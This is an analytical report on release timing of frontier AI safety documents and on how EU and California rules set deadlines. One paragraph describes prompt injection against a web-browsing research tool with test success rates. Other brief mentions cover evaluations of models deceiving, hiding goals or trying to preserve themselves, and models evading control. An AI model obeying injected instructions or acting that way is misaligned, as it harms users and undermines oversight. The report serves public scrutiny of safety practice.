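# When frontier AI developers publish safety documents: release timing before and after the EU and California rules

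## What developers publish at release, and how to tell whether it is late

Frontier AI developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. When they release a model, most of them also publish documents describing what it can do, which dangers they tested for, what they found and what safeguards they added. For several years they did this voluntarily. The European Union's AI Act began to place duties on them on 2 August 2025, and a California law, SB 53, followed on 1 January 2026. In early 2025, some of the documents came out weeks after the model and some had not come out at all. Checking whether the laws made developers more punctual requires a list of dates, which depend on which document counts and when a release begins.

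### The documents

The model card is the oldest form of release document. *System Cards and the Public Form of AI Accountability* (Samadi, 2026) traces it to a 2019 proposal for a short sheet that would accompany a trained model and give its intended uses, test results and limits. Google still uses the name. Its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card*, dated 16 April 2025, covers the model's inputs and outputs, its training data in very general terms, the hardware, a page of benchmark scores against rival models, and known limitations. The safety numbers are in one small table of five automated tests, each comparing the model with the older Gemini 1.5 Pro (a change of −3.6% in policy violations in text answers, for instance). The card mentions that Google also tested for dangerous capabilities but gives no results from those tests.

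A system card is broader than a model card. It describes the model as users encounter it, including the filters and usage rules around it, and explains why the developer judged the whole system fit to release. Meta used the name in 2022 for explanations of entire products, starting with the ranking of the Instagram feed, and OpenAI and Anthropic use it for their release documents. According to Samadi, OpenAI reports in its GPT-4 card that more than fifty experts took part in adversarial testing and safety assessment, and concedes that many of its evaluations are incomplete. Anthropic's card for Claude 4 covers weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous behaviour, and explains how Anthropic decided to release Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards than Claude Sonnet 4. The names don't reliably indicate the contents, though. Google's "model cards" often include much of what OpenAI would put in a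 system card.

Framework reports cover fewer topics in more depth. A safety framework is a developer's standing policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. A framework report gives one model's results against that policy. Google's framework defines "critical capability levels", at which a model without extra safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm, and sets lower "alert thresholds" as an early warning. According to Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard cybersecurity challenges in an older set but completed none of the 13 in a newer set from start to finish. These results reached the alert threshold but not the critical capability level.

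Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) gives the same cyber result in one row of a table. The framework report adds how Google modelled the attacks, what outside testers concluded, and that they tested an earlier version of the model, similar to the final one. Google DeepMind, the Google division that builds Gemini, similarly says that its safety reports contain the full results and its model cards contain summaries.

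The last type of document is the technical report, which Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) likens to an academic paper. It mostly covers how the developer built the model and how well the model performs. Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes the architecture, the chips and the share of the training run that the chips spent computing (93.4%), and covers safety evaluations at the end.

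The developer writes all of these documents about its own product and decides what to include. Samadi thinks the documents support outside scrutiny but don't replace audits or regulators' access, which seems right. A reader of a good card can at least see which test led to which conclusion.

### Why it matters when they come

For most outsiders, the release document is the only evidence that the developer followed its own policy. The policy OpenAI applied to GPT-4o barred the release of a model that still carried high risk in a tracked category after safeguards, and the risk ratings in the system card let readers see how OpenAI had applied that rule. If the card is missing at release, people use the model and build products on it with only the company's word that it followed its policy. In Dataconomy's *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin* (2025), the policy researcher Peter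 Wildeford argues that Google had provided so little information about Gemini 2.5 Pro, weeks after its launch, that nobody could verify the company's public safety commitments. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, quote Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute as saying that nobody would accept a car or a plane on the promise of looking into its safety later.

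The comparison is a little unfair, because a company that publishes late may still have tested on time. Google told Nolan and Kahn that it had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro before release, which may well be true, but outsiders had nothing to check the claim against. Counting days therefore measures how promptly a company publishes, not how carefully it tested or whether the document is any good.

At the White House in July 2023, Google and other leading companies also pledged to publish such a report for every major public release more powerful than the state of the art at the time. The reports would include safety evaluations, significant limitations and the results of adversarial testing. In Seoul in May 2024, Google also promised to disclose capabilities, limitations and the outcomes of risk assessments. The passages Nolan and Kahn quote from the two pledges set no deadline.

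### Counting the days

Documentation lag is a subtraction:

lag = date of the first public safety document about the model − date of first outside access

First outside access means the first day on which users outside the company could use the model, even if it was labeled "experimental", "preview" or "beta". The delay runs from that day until the developer publishes a safety document. A launch post full of benchmark scores does not count as one.

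For example, Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 in Google AI Studio, a tool for software developers, and to Gemini Advanced users in the Gemini app (Kavukcuoglu, 2025). The first model card is dated 16 April, a lag of 22 days.

Other start and end points give very different answers. Google declared the model generally available, meaning stable and ready for production use, on 17 June (Doshi, 2025, *We're expanding our Gemini 2.5 family of models*). The technical report is also dated 17 June.

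| Clock stops at | Days from first outside access (25 March 2025) | Days from general availability (17 June 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| First model card, 16 April | 22 | −62 (early) |
| Model card with framework results, 9 May | 45 | −39 (early) |
| Technical report, 17 June | 84 | 0 |

The same release is therefore 84 days late or 62 days early, depending on how the days are counted. Google's own schedule fits the right-hand column. In the April card, Google promised one technical report per model family, to follow once the 2.5 series was generally available, and by that standard the June report was exactly on time. This schedule has some merit, because Google revised the model more than once that spring, and a long report on the March version would have been out of date within weeks.

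But that justifies publishing a short document first and a longer one later. It is a poor reason to start the clock in June. Doshi herself writes that organisations such as Snap had already been using the latest versions in production for weeks. *Gemini 2.5* (Basu Mallick and Kilpatrick, 2025) states that the model made generally available on 17 June was identical to the preview labelled 06-05, so the public already had it. Starting the clock at general availability would also let a developer avoid being late for as long as it called a product experimental. The date of first outside access is harder to manipulate, and it is when users are first exposed to any risks the model carries.

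Measuring only to the first safety document, on the other hand, is generous to developers, because a thin card counts as much as a thorough one. The version of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) dated 9 May contains framework results missing from the April card. It reports that the model had reached the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks, though not the critical level, and that Google was planning more frequent tests and faster safeguards in response. Google may have added this at any time between 16 April and 9 May, so users waited at most 45 days for it. The 22-day lag is correct for Google's first safety document but understates how long the public waited for the most important finding.

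### Codes, and which releases count

Each major release gets one of four codes:

- Same-day: the developer published a safety document about the model on or before the day of first outside access.
- Late, with the number of days: the document came afterwards. Gemini 2.5 Pro is "late, 22 days", whatever one makes of the dispute over whether Google broke its promises.
- Predecessor's document only: the developer relied on the safety document of an earlier or sibling model and published none about this one. If it publishes one later, the release becomes "late".
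- None found: a search turned up nothing. This is weaker than saying that nothing existed.

Developers sometimes have a legitimate reason to rely on a predecessor. Google deliberately sets its alert thresholds well below the critical levels, so that if one model stays under a threshold, the company can assume that models built before the next round of tests will stay under the critical level. The May card applies this reasoning to Gemini 2.5, which Google had expected to be safe based on its tests of Gemini 2.0. The assumption is reasonable when progress is gradual, but it is still a forecast. A reader who gets only the older model's document has no measurement of the new one, so this case needs its own code.

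Some documents are borderline cases. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026), a model card, refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro card for the training data, known limitations, safety policies and safeguards, and to the older model's framework report for details of the evaluations. But it also reports new safety results for Gemini 3.1 Pro, including a score of 1.27 on a test of machine-learning research, on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 1.04. These results make it a document about Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the predecessor code does not apply.

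A major release is a developer's most capable model at launch, or a variant marketed as such. Models are compared with the developer's own range because the White House pledge covered only models more powerful than any then available, so a company slightly behind the leaders could release its flagship without publishing a report. Variants are included because they sometimes produce the worrying result. Google at first could not rule out that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version of Gemini 2.5 built to reason for longer, had reached the critical level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, though later analysis put it below that level. The definition relies on developers' marketing claims, such as "our most intelligent AI model" in Google's launch post for 2.5 Pro. It also leaves out smaller models such as Gemini 2.5 Flash, for which a developer's publishing habits could be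 better or worse.

### Where the dates are weak

Some documents are dated only by month. The model card and the framework report for Gemini 3 Pro are both dated November 2025, and the Gemini 3.1 Pro card is dated February 2026. If a model is released to users on the 18th of a thirty-day month, a card dated only by month could have been published the same day or up to twelve days late, and the exact date has to come from another record.

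An index page can be more misleading. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists the cards by the date of their last update, which for Gemini 2.5 Pro is 27 June 2025. Anyone who took that for the publication date would calculate a lag of 94 days instead of 22. The Deep Think card gives a single date, labelled "published/updated".

Developers also edit cards without changing the date. Google briefly posted its *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) on 18 November 2025 before withdrawing it, and another website kept a copy. That copy does not mention Deep Think. The version Google hosted later has the same date line but reports safety tests in Deep Think mode and calls them consistent with "the original Gemini 3 Pro assessment", so that passage must have been added. The later version also makes a weaker claim about harmful manipulation. It says the model "does not reach" the alert thresholds, where the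 copy says it "did not near" them. Google may have changed those words within hours, before the official release, and a third-party copy of a withdrawn draft is not strong evidence. But readers could not tell from the card itself that anything had changed. Samadi raises a similar concern about OpenAI's move from fixed PDFs to web pages that it can update.

An archived copy proves that a document existed by the day the copy was saved, but not how long it had been up. A lag between release and publication calculated from that day is therefore a maximum. A report that the document was still missing gives a minimum. Nolan and Kahn wrote on 9 April 2025 that Google had still not published a card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Dataconomy was reporting criticism of the card by 18 April. Press coverage alone therefore puts the lag between 15 and 24 days, and Google's printed date of 16 April falls within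 that range.

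## Early 2025: safety documents that came late or not at all

The releases that drew complaints in early 2025 were a minority. Of nine prominent releases by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic between January and July, five very probably had a safety document on release day, two got one about three weeks later, and two never got one of their own. The list isn't exhaustive and leaves out smaller models such as o3-mini, which OpenAI presented as a cost-efficient option. It includes GPT-4.1 because the dispute over that release was about whether it was a frontier model, which OpenAI denied.

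| Release (2025) | First outside access | First safety document | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI deep research | 2 February | 25 February | Late, 23 days |
| Anthropic Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February | With the release | Same-day |
| OpenAI GPT-4.5 | 27 February | 27 February | Same-day |
| Google Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March | 16 April | Late, 22 days |
| OpenAI GPT-4.1 | 14 April | No system card; some test results on 14 May | None found |
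| OpenAI o3 | 16 April | 16 April | Same-day |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 4 | 22 May | May, no day given | Same-day (probable) |
| OpenAI o3-pro | 10 June | Only o3's card, 16 April | Predecessor's document only |
| OpenAI ChatGPT agent | 17 July | 17 July | Same-day |

OpenAI published system cards for GPT-4.5, o3 and ChatGPT agent on the day it released each one. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list GPT-4.5 on 27 February and o3 on 16 April, and the system cards for GPT-4.5 (OpenAI, 2025) and for o3 and the smaller o4-mini (OpenAI, 2025) carry the same dates. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (OpenAI, 2025) came out on 17 July, the day the product launched.

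The evidence for Anthropic is weaker. In late March, the AI policy newsletter Transformer contrasted Google with Anthropic, which it said did release cards with its models. Anthropic's newest model was then Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The Claude 4 card gives only the month, so the date alone would allow a lag of up to nine days. But when reporters listed the companies that had fallen behind on safety disclosure that spring and summer, they named Google, OpenAI and Meta, but not Anthropic.

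OpenAI accounts for three of the four releases with late or missing safety documents, but also for three of those whose documents came on time. It published GPT-4.5's card on time, two days after the overdue card for deep research, and o3's card on time, two days after releasing GPT-4.1 without one. OpenAI evidently could publish on time, and it did so for releases it presented as big steps but not for those it could describe as limited, specialised or a new setting of an old model. Google has only one entry, too few to say much about its habits.

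### Deep research

Deep research is a ChatGPT feature that browses the web for up to half an hour and returns a long report with citations. It ran on an early version of o3, more than two months before OpenAI released o3 itself. In the launch post, OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025), the company reported a score of 26.6% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of over 3,000 expert-level questions, against 13.0% for the next-best model. (Deep research could search the web and run code while answering, so the comparison flatters it.)

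At first, only subscribers to ChatGPT's Pro plan could use Deep Research. The day after launch, OpenAI added a short note to its post saying that it had tested the early version of o3, rated it "medium" risk on its own scale, and would publish a system card when it opened the feature to Plus subscribers. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's Deep Research feature gets an upgrade and becomes widely available* (2025) records that wider access and the card both came on 25 February. OpenAI kept to its timetable, but Pro users had the product for 23 days with only a one-word rating.

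OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) included much that the note had left out. It reported that this was the first model the company had rated medium risk for cybersecurity. Without web access, the model solved 82% of high-school-level hacking exercises, 55% of college-level ones and 47% of professional ones. Its college-level score was nearly three times that of o1, OpenAI's earlier reasoning model. OpenAI also wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, and that it expected them to reach that level, which its framework classed as high risk, soon.

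Some of the findings mattered to ordinary users as well. A tool that reads web pages can encounter instructions that an attacker has hidden there, a trick known as prompt injection. In one small test with images, such attacks worked in 18.5% of 27 attempts before OpenAI's fixes and 2.6% of 38 attempts after them. OpenAI warned that real attacks would sometimes be more advanced than its tests. That warning would have been of some use to Pro users, who had been using the tool on the open web since the first day.

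OpenAI explained that it was releasing the product in stages. It wrote in the card that it had finished its safety tests, framework evaluations and internal reviews before the Pro launch, and had used the following weeks to probe selected risks further. Staged access is a sensible precaution, since a company can watch a small group of users more closely than a large one, but it isn't a reason to give the small group less safety information. If OpenAI had the main results by 2 February, it could have published them then and added the later ones on 25 February.

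GPT-4.5 makes the explanation harder to accept, because limited access evidently didn't stop OpenAI from publishing that model's card the day it released the model. OpenAI called GPT-4.5 a "research preview" and also limited it to Pro users in ChatGPT at first.

It is less clear whether the delay broke a promise. OpenAI, like Google, had signed the White House pledge. The launch was hard to describe as non-public, since anyone could buy a Pro subscription, but the pledge set no deadline. The reaction was modest. A public petition, *Demand for Immediate Release of OpenAI's Deep Research System Card*, asked why the company was holding back the document when Pro users already had the product. When the newsletter Transformer asked about safety testing, OpenAI supplied some information, which helped the newsletter's readers but was no substitute for publishing the system card.

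### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google's delay was a day shorter than OpenAI's but caused much more controversy. Transformer called the launch "one of the most irresponsible in recent memory" and noted that Google's announcement did not contain the word "safety". Part of its argument was that Google claimed Gemini 2.5 Pro was better than OpenAI's and Anthropic's models but had published nothing about whether it was also more dangerous. Both companies had recently warned that those models were close to being able to help someone build a biological weapon.

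On 2 April, Google told Nolan and Kahn that it had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro and that a report was on its way. The model card followed two weeks later. According to *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025), the company rejected as "inaccurate" any suggestion that it had gone back on its commitments. It still called the model a preview and repeated that a fuller report would come "once per model family".

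By Google's own account of Gemini 2.5 Pro, its promise covered the model from March, even though the release was labelled a preview. The White House text, as Transformer quotes it, covers "all new significant model public releases" that are "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and the quoted passage doesn't exempt previews. Google was making the model widely available to American college students, and said that it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins".

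Google has a better case on timing. The pledges set no deadline, so the company could say in April that it was keeping its word, and that was literally true. But a pledge with no deadline does little for someone using the model in its first three weeks.

Google's claim that it tested the model before release is harder to judge, because a company can run some evaluations before launch and others afterwards. Kevin Bankston, an adviser on AI governance at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, offered two possible explanations for the late card. Google may not have finished its safety tests when it released the model, and still not have finished by mid-April. Or it may have finished them but adopted a policy of withholding results until the model reached all users. The framework results in the May version of the card are consistent with either explanation.

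Bankston also worried that a report published "once per model family" might never cover retrained models. Developers often retrain a model for a narrower purpose, such as coding or cybersecurity, and the new version can behave very differently from the original. OpenAI faced a similar dispute that April, after it revised its safety framework. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told CyberScoop that people could reasonably disagree about whether retrained models need testing, and that it was better to drop a commitment than to keep it on paper and ignore it. But he wanted the company to be clearer that it had backed away from the commitment.

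### GPT-4.1

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April through its API, which lets software developers build the model into their own products. It published benchmark scores but said there would be no system card because GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model". Kahn and Nolan report OpenAI's reasoning that its reasoning models, such as o3 and o4-mini, beat GPT-4.1 on many benchmarks. They found this reasoning incomplete because OpenAI was advertising GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, whose safety evaluation had shown some risks, though below the level that would have blocked release. Without a system card, nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether GPT-4.1 had gone past that level.

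OpenAI's position is consistent with the wording of the White House pledge, because a model weaker than the company's own best is not "more powerful than the current industry frontier". GPT-4.1 also would not strictly count as a major release under the definition used for the table. The voluntary code that the G7 countries adopted in October 2023 is broader. In the passage Nolan and Kahn quote, companies undertake to report the capabilities, limitations and proper uses of "advanced AI systems", which need not be the most advanced. OpenAI's launch material covered the capabilities.

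If o3 is more capable than GPT-4.1 and stays below OpenAI's danger thresholds, GPT-4.1 very likely does too. That inference is fair for weapons and hacking risks. It is much weaker for how GPT-4.1 handles harmful requests, because a model's willingness to refuse depends on its own training and does not simply rise or fall with ability. A customer building a product on GPT-4.1 would have wanted figures on its refusals, and could not have got them from the system cards for GPT-4o or o3.

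OpenAI published some safety results for GPT-4.1 a month later, on 14 May, when it brought the model into ChatGPT and opened a Safety Evaluations Hub, a web page of test results for its models. The release notes call the GPT-4.1 results detailed, but the hub's announcement, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI promises greater transparency on model hallucinations and harmful content*, refers to "a subset" of the company's safety results. The results covered harmful content, attempts to get around safeguards, false statements, and whether a model gives a developer's instructions priority over a user's.

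The table lists "none found" for GPT-4.1 because the hub compares many models without discussing GPT-4.1's risks or the decision to release it. This was a close call, and if the hub counted as a safety document, it would be thirty days late. The hub covered much of the missing information on everyday misuse but left out the framework tests and any findings by outside testers. In its entry in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, where companies describe how they follow the G7 code, OpenAI says it reports such findings in system cards and cites outside evaluators' work on o1.

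VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4.1 and 4.1 mini to ChatGPT* recommended GPT-4.1 to small teams under pressure to ship quickly "without compromising safety or compliance". The advice may have been good, but businesses choosing a model had no published safety results to check it against for the first month after GPT-4.1's release.

### o3-pro

On 10 June OpenAI released o3-pro, a version of o3 that thinks for longer before it answers. It published no new system card and instead referred readers to o3's, by then eight weeks old, explaining in the release notes that o3-pro "uses the same underlying model".

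This is the most technical of OpenAI's three explanations, and it has some merit. The extra thinking changes how much computation the model spends on an answer, not what it learned in training, so its refusal behaviour would probably carry over. Independent scores also suggest a small difference between o3-pro and o3. *o3-pro*, a page from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, ranks o3-pro first of the 121 models in its database at the time of release, but both models score 147 on Epoch's overall index. o3-pro did better than o3 on a test of understanding long stories (97% against 89%) and slightly worse on a set of visual puzzles (59% against 61%).

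OpenAI described a larger gap between o3-pro and o3 when marketing o3-pro. Its expert reviewers preferred o3-pro in every category tested, including science and programming, and o3-pro was more likely to answer a question correctly in all four attempts. That reliability would be as useful to someone misusing chemistry as it is to a chemist.

In its February deep research card, OpenAI warned that its framework tests gave only a lower bound on what a model could do, and that longer runs, among other things, might reveal more capability. By June it was selling longer runs, which gave the model more time to think. OpenAI had also rated its models in the February card as just short of the high-risk threshold for biology, so even a small improvement could change the rating.

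In its August *GPT-5* system card, OpenAI again declined to rerun its ordinary safety tests on the "pro" setting, explaining that results for the standard setting were "strong proxies". But it did test the pro setting on biology, because the standard model was close to the threshold and more computation could raise the score. The same reasoning seems to apply to o3-pro. OpenAI may have run such a check in June without saying so, though a paragraph would have been enough to report it.

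Whether any of this breached a commitment depends on whether the commitment covered systems as well as models. The White House pledge concerned new models, and o3-pro arguably wasn't one. In the Seoul commitments of 2024, which OpenAI also signed, companies agreed to report "model or system capabilities", in the wording Transformer quotes. A model with much more time to think is a different system, and OpenAI calls its own release document a system card.

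### What the punctual cards contained

Critics complained that the documents were thin as well as late. Bankston called Google's six-page April card "meager" and saw it as a sign of a race to the bottom on safety and transparency. Reporters complained similarly about Meta's Llama 4 card.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, compared the companies' documents in July 2025. Its page counts for the three developers differ widely:

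| Card | Total pages | Tests for severe risks | Outside testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | 122 | 36 | 2 |
| o3 and o4-mini | 31.5 | 16 | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (preview) | 17 | 8 | 0.5 |

Anthropic devoted 29 pages of the document to whether the model deceives people, hides its goals or tries to preserve itself. The institute considered this assessment the first of its kind in the industry. Anthropic also published a separate 25-page report on the safeguards for Claude Opus 4.

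A card's length is only a rough measure of its detail. The institute rated Google's account of its cybersecurity tests as highly detailed and OpenAI's as moderately detailed, although OpenAI's card is nearly twice as long. Google had by then expanded its card from six pages to 17, so the April complaints were out of date by the summer, at least on cyberattacks. They still applied to outside testing, which Google covered in only half a page. OpenAI gave the subject more than twice as much space, in a card less than a third the length of Anthropic's.

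Some critics had already concluded that voluntary promises were not enough. Bankston told Nolan and Kahn that if developers kept falling short, lawmakers would have to write and enforce transparency requirements that companies could not shirk. Transformer went further, arguing that only regulation would make companies behave responsibly.

### The letter from UK lawmakers

The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro's late model card continued for months after Google published it. At the end of August 2025, Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, reported that 60 UK lawmakers had signed an open letter, published by the activist group PauseAI, accusing Google DeepMind of violating the Seoul commitments. The signatories called the late card a "failure to honour" those commitments and said it lacked substantive detail about external evaluations. They also criticised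 Google for refusing to confirm whether government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the British government, had taken part.

The Seoul text supported this last complaint more firmly than the one about lateness. Companies had agreed to explain "how, if at all" governments and other outsiders were involved in assessing their models, though they could withhold details that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information. Confirming that an institute had tested a model would hardly reveal a trade secret, but in April Google had not answered Nolan and Kahn's question about such testing.

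The lawmakers asked Google to define deployment as the moment a model becomes publicly accessible, set a fixed timetable for publishing safety reports, and name all outside testers with the dates of their work. The first two requests concern points left open to dispute in Seoul, where the companies had not agreed on a starting point or a deadline. One of the lawmakers who signed, Lord Browne of Ladyton, warned of "a dangerous race" to deploy ever more powerful AI if leading companies treated such commitments as optional.

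Google replied that it stood by its testing and reporting and was meeting its public commitments, including those made in Seoul. It added that the UK institute and other third parties check its models, and that Gemini 2.5 was "no exception". Google thus answered the question about the institute five months after the release. The statement Nolan quotes includes no testing dates and does not commit Google to publishing its next model card sooner.

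## What the EU and California rules require, and by when

The British lawmakers wanted a fixed starting point and a deadline for safety reports, and within about a month California had enacted both. On 29 September 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, which requires developers to publish a report on each new frontier model by the day they deploy it. The EU also had a release-day deadline for companies that signed its Code of Practice, but that report goes to a regulator, and the public may never see it.

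### The AI Act

Article 53 of the AI Act applies to every company that puts a general-purpose AI model on the EU market. The company must write technical documentation that covers how it trained and tested the model and the results of its evaluations. It must give this documentation to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, if the office asks for it. It must also tell businesses that build the model into their own products what the model can and cannot do. The only document about the model that the company must publish under Article 53 is a summary of the content it used for training, which has little to do with safety tests.

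Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable models, whose failures could cause large-scale harm. A model is in this group once its training has used more than 10^25 computing operations, unless the developer persuades the Commission otherwise. The developer must evaluate the model, using adversarial tests among other methods. It must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft. Article 55 does not require the developer to publish the results, and it sets no date for a safety report.

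Both articles began to apply on 2 August 2025, although models already on the EU market by then have until August 2027 to comply. For the first year, a company that ignored the articles was breaking the law, but the Commission could not fine it. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself, order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, and impose fines.

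The EU deadline is counted from the day the company places the model on the market, which means first supplying it for distribution or use in the EU as part of its business, paid or free. The definition has no exception for previews, so a free beta that Europeans can use should count, but a launch in the United States alone does not. Lidiard and colleagues note in *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* (2026), a report for the research organisation GovAI, that developers sometimes hold models back from Europe. A company could therefore meet the EU deadline even if Americans had already been using the model for a month.

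### The Code of Practice

The AI Act leaves most of the practical detail to the Code of Practice, whose final version came out on 10 July 2025. Signing is voluntary; OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, and Meta refused. Signatories can use the Code to show that they comply with the Act, though following it is not conclusive proof. A company that does not sign has the same legal duties but has not promised to deliver a report on release day.

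The Code's transparency chapter covers Article 53. Signatories must complete a model's documentation by the time they place the model on the market, according to *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025), an unofficial full text maintained by one of the drafters. They give the documentation to the AI Office on request, and normally give downstream businesses the parts meant for them within 14 days of a request. Signatories are "encouraged to consider" whether to publish any of it.

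The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, drafted by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, contains the deadlines that matter most for frontier models. Signatories must approve their safety framework at least two weeks before placing a model on the market, and must complete a full assessment of the model's systemic risks before doing so. They must also give the AI Office a Model Report "by the time they place a model on the market".

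The Model Report must contain much more than a typical system card. It has to include all evaluation results relevant to the systemic risks, explain how the company ran and scored each test, and give at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The company must also describe the access and resources it gave its testers, and how it expects to develop the model over the next six months. It can't black out passages unless national security law requires it to. Companies would probably not publish all of this. Under the AI Act, the AI Office must treat what it receives as confidential.

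A signatory may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office thinks it is acting in good faith. In the meantime, it must send an interim report explaining why it considers the risks acceptable, what could undermine that judgement, and whether the model changes the wider risk landscape. The detailed test results can come later, so for the first three weeks the regulator might have the company's conclusion without most of the evidence behind it.

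Fifteen business days, or three weeks, is about as long as the delays that caused complaints in early 2025. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, which launched on 25 March, that period would have ended on 15 April, one day before Google published the model card. The drafters evidently accepted that a company might need time after a launch to finish the paperwork, but they required it to explain why it released the model first.

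The Code is stricter about later changes to a model. A signatory must update the Model Report if it has reason to think that its original case for the model's safety no longer holds. The drafters' examples include further training, new tools, and an increase in the computing power the model uses when it answers. o3-pro is an example of the last change. If the extra computing power changed the model's capabilities enough to weaken the original safety case, a signatory would have to finish a new risk assessment and update the report before releasing such a product. It would then have to send the update to the AI Office within five business days of approving it. Signatories must also update the reports for their most capable models every six months, with some exceptions.

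The chapter's terms for public disclosure are much looser. Signatories must publish a summary of the Model Report only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". The summary gives a high-level account of the risk assessment and safeguards, and the company can remove sensitive commercial information. A company doesn't have to publish a summary for a model that qualifies as "similarly safe or safer" compared with one already assessed. The Code sets no deadline for publication, so a company could send its Model Report to the AI Office on time, publish a summary two months later, and still comply with the Code's wording.

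### SB 53

California's deadline is much simpler. The statute, reproduced in full in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a frontier developer to publish a transparency report "before, or concurrently with, deploying a new frontier model". The same deadline applies to "a substantially modified version" of an existing model, with no provision for an extension or an interim report.

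Under California's SB 53, a developer deploys a model when it lets anyone outside the company use, change or copy it, or build it into other software, even if it calls the release a preview or limits it to one subscription plan. California's starting point is therefore very close to the day of first outside access. If SB 53 had applied to deep research, and assuming the early version of o3 was large enough to count, OpenAI would have owed a report on the day Pro subscribers got the feature, not 23 days later.

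The one exception is access whose primary purpose is to develop or evaluate the model, so an outside laboratory can test a model before any report exists. Early-access programmes are harder to classify. For example, a bank that gets a model before everyone else and uses it to look for flaws in its own software is arguably both a customer and a tester. Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead*, a guide for companies' chief lawyers, sensibly recommends identifying every use that may count as deployment.

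California's law defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU figure. Developers have to count the original training run and everything they add afterwards. If a company uses 9 × 10^25 operations to train a base model and another 2 × 10^25 to teach it to reason, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the finished model is covered. Only a handful of models exceeded the threshold when Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* appeared in 2026, and analysts expected about 30 by 2027. The article interprets the law as applying to any developer whose models people in California can use, wherever the company is based.

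Every frontier developer must include seven items in the report:

- its website
- a way for people to contact it
- the model's release date
- the languages the model supports
- the kinds of output it produces
- its intended uses
- any general restrictions on its use

None of the seven items requires a developer to report safety tests. Large frontier developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk from the model, the results, how far outside evaluators took part, and what else they did to follow their safety framework. A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates had combined revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Developers may put all of this in a system card or model card, so a company that already published a good card at release needed to change very little.

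Even for large companies, the required safety content is narrow. The statute defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) describes the report as also covering the model's capabilities and limitations, but the statutory list includes neither. The list also omits refusal rates and ordinary factual errors. If SB 53 had applied to GPT-4.1, OpenAI could have complied without publishing most of what it later put on its Safety Evaluations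 Hub.

SB 53 also doesn't define "substantially modified". Large developers must instead explain in their safety frameworks how they decide when a change is big enough to require a new report. This partly answers Kevin Bankston's worry about undocumented retrained models, since developers now need a stated rule and can face penalties for breaking it. But they write the rule themselves, so a company could plausibly decide that o3-pro was the same model with a longer time limit and needed no report. The EU drafters addressed that case more directly, though in a document that isn't public.

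SB 53 also requires large developers to publish their safety framework, review it every year, and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. About every three months, they must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from using their models internally. Any frontier developer can redact its public documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. Only large developers face penalties for missing or deficient reports, which can reach $1 million per violation.

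### How California is applying the law

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and California was still working out how to implement it that autumn. The main account is *Trust but Verify*, a November report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank. They describe a bargain in which the state trusts developers to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while public bodies gain the power to check their claims. They think several choices will shape the law for years, including which companies it should cover, how detailed safety frameworks should be, and how officials should sort through incident reports.

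California's statute leaves little to decide about the publication deadline, but which models and developers it covers is less settled. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and of the two classes of developer. If the legislature later changes the 10^26 threshold, a model could need a report even though a similar model released the year before did not.

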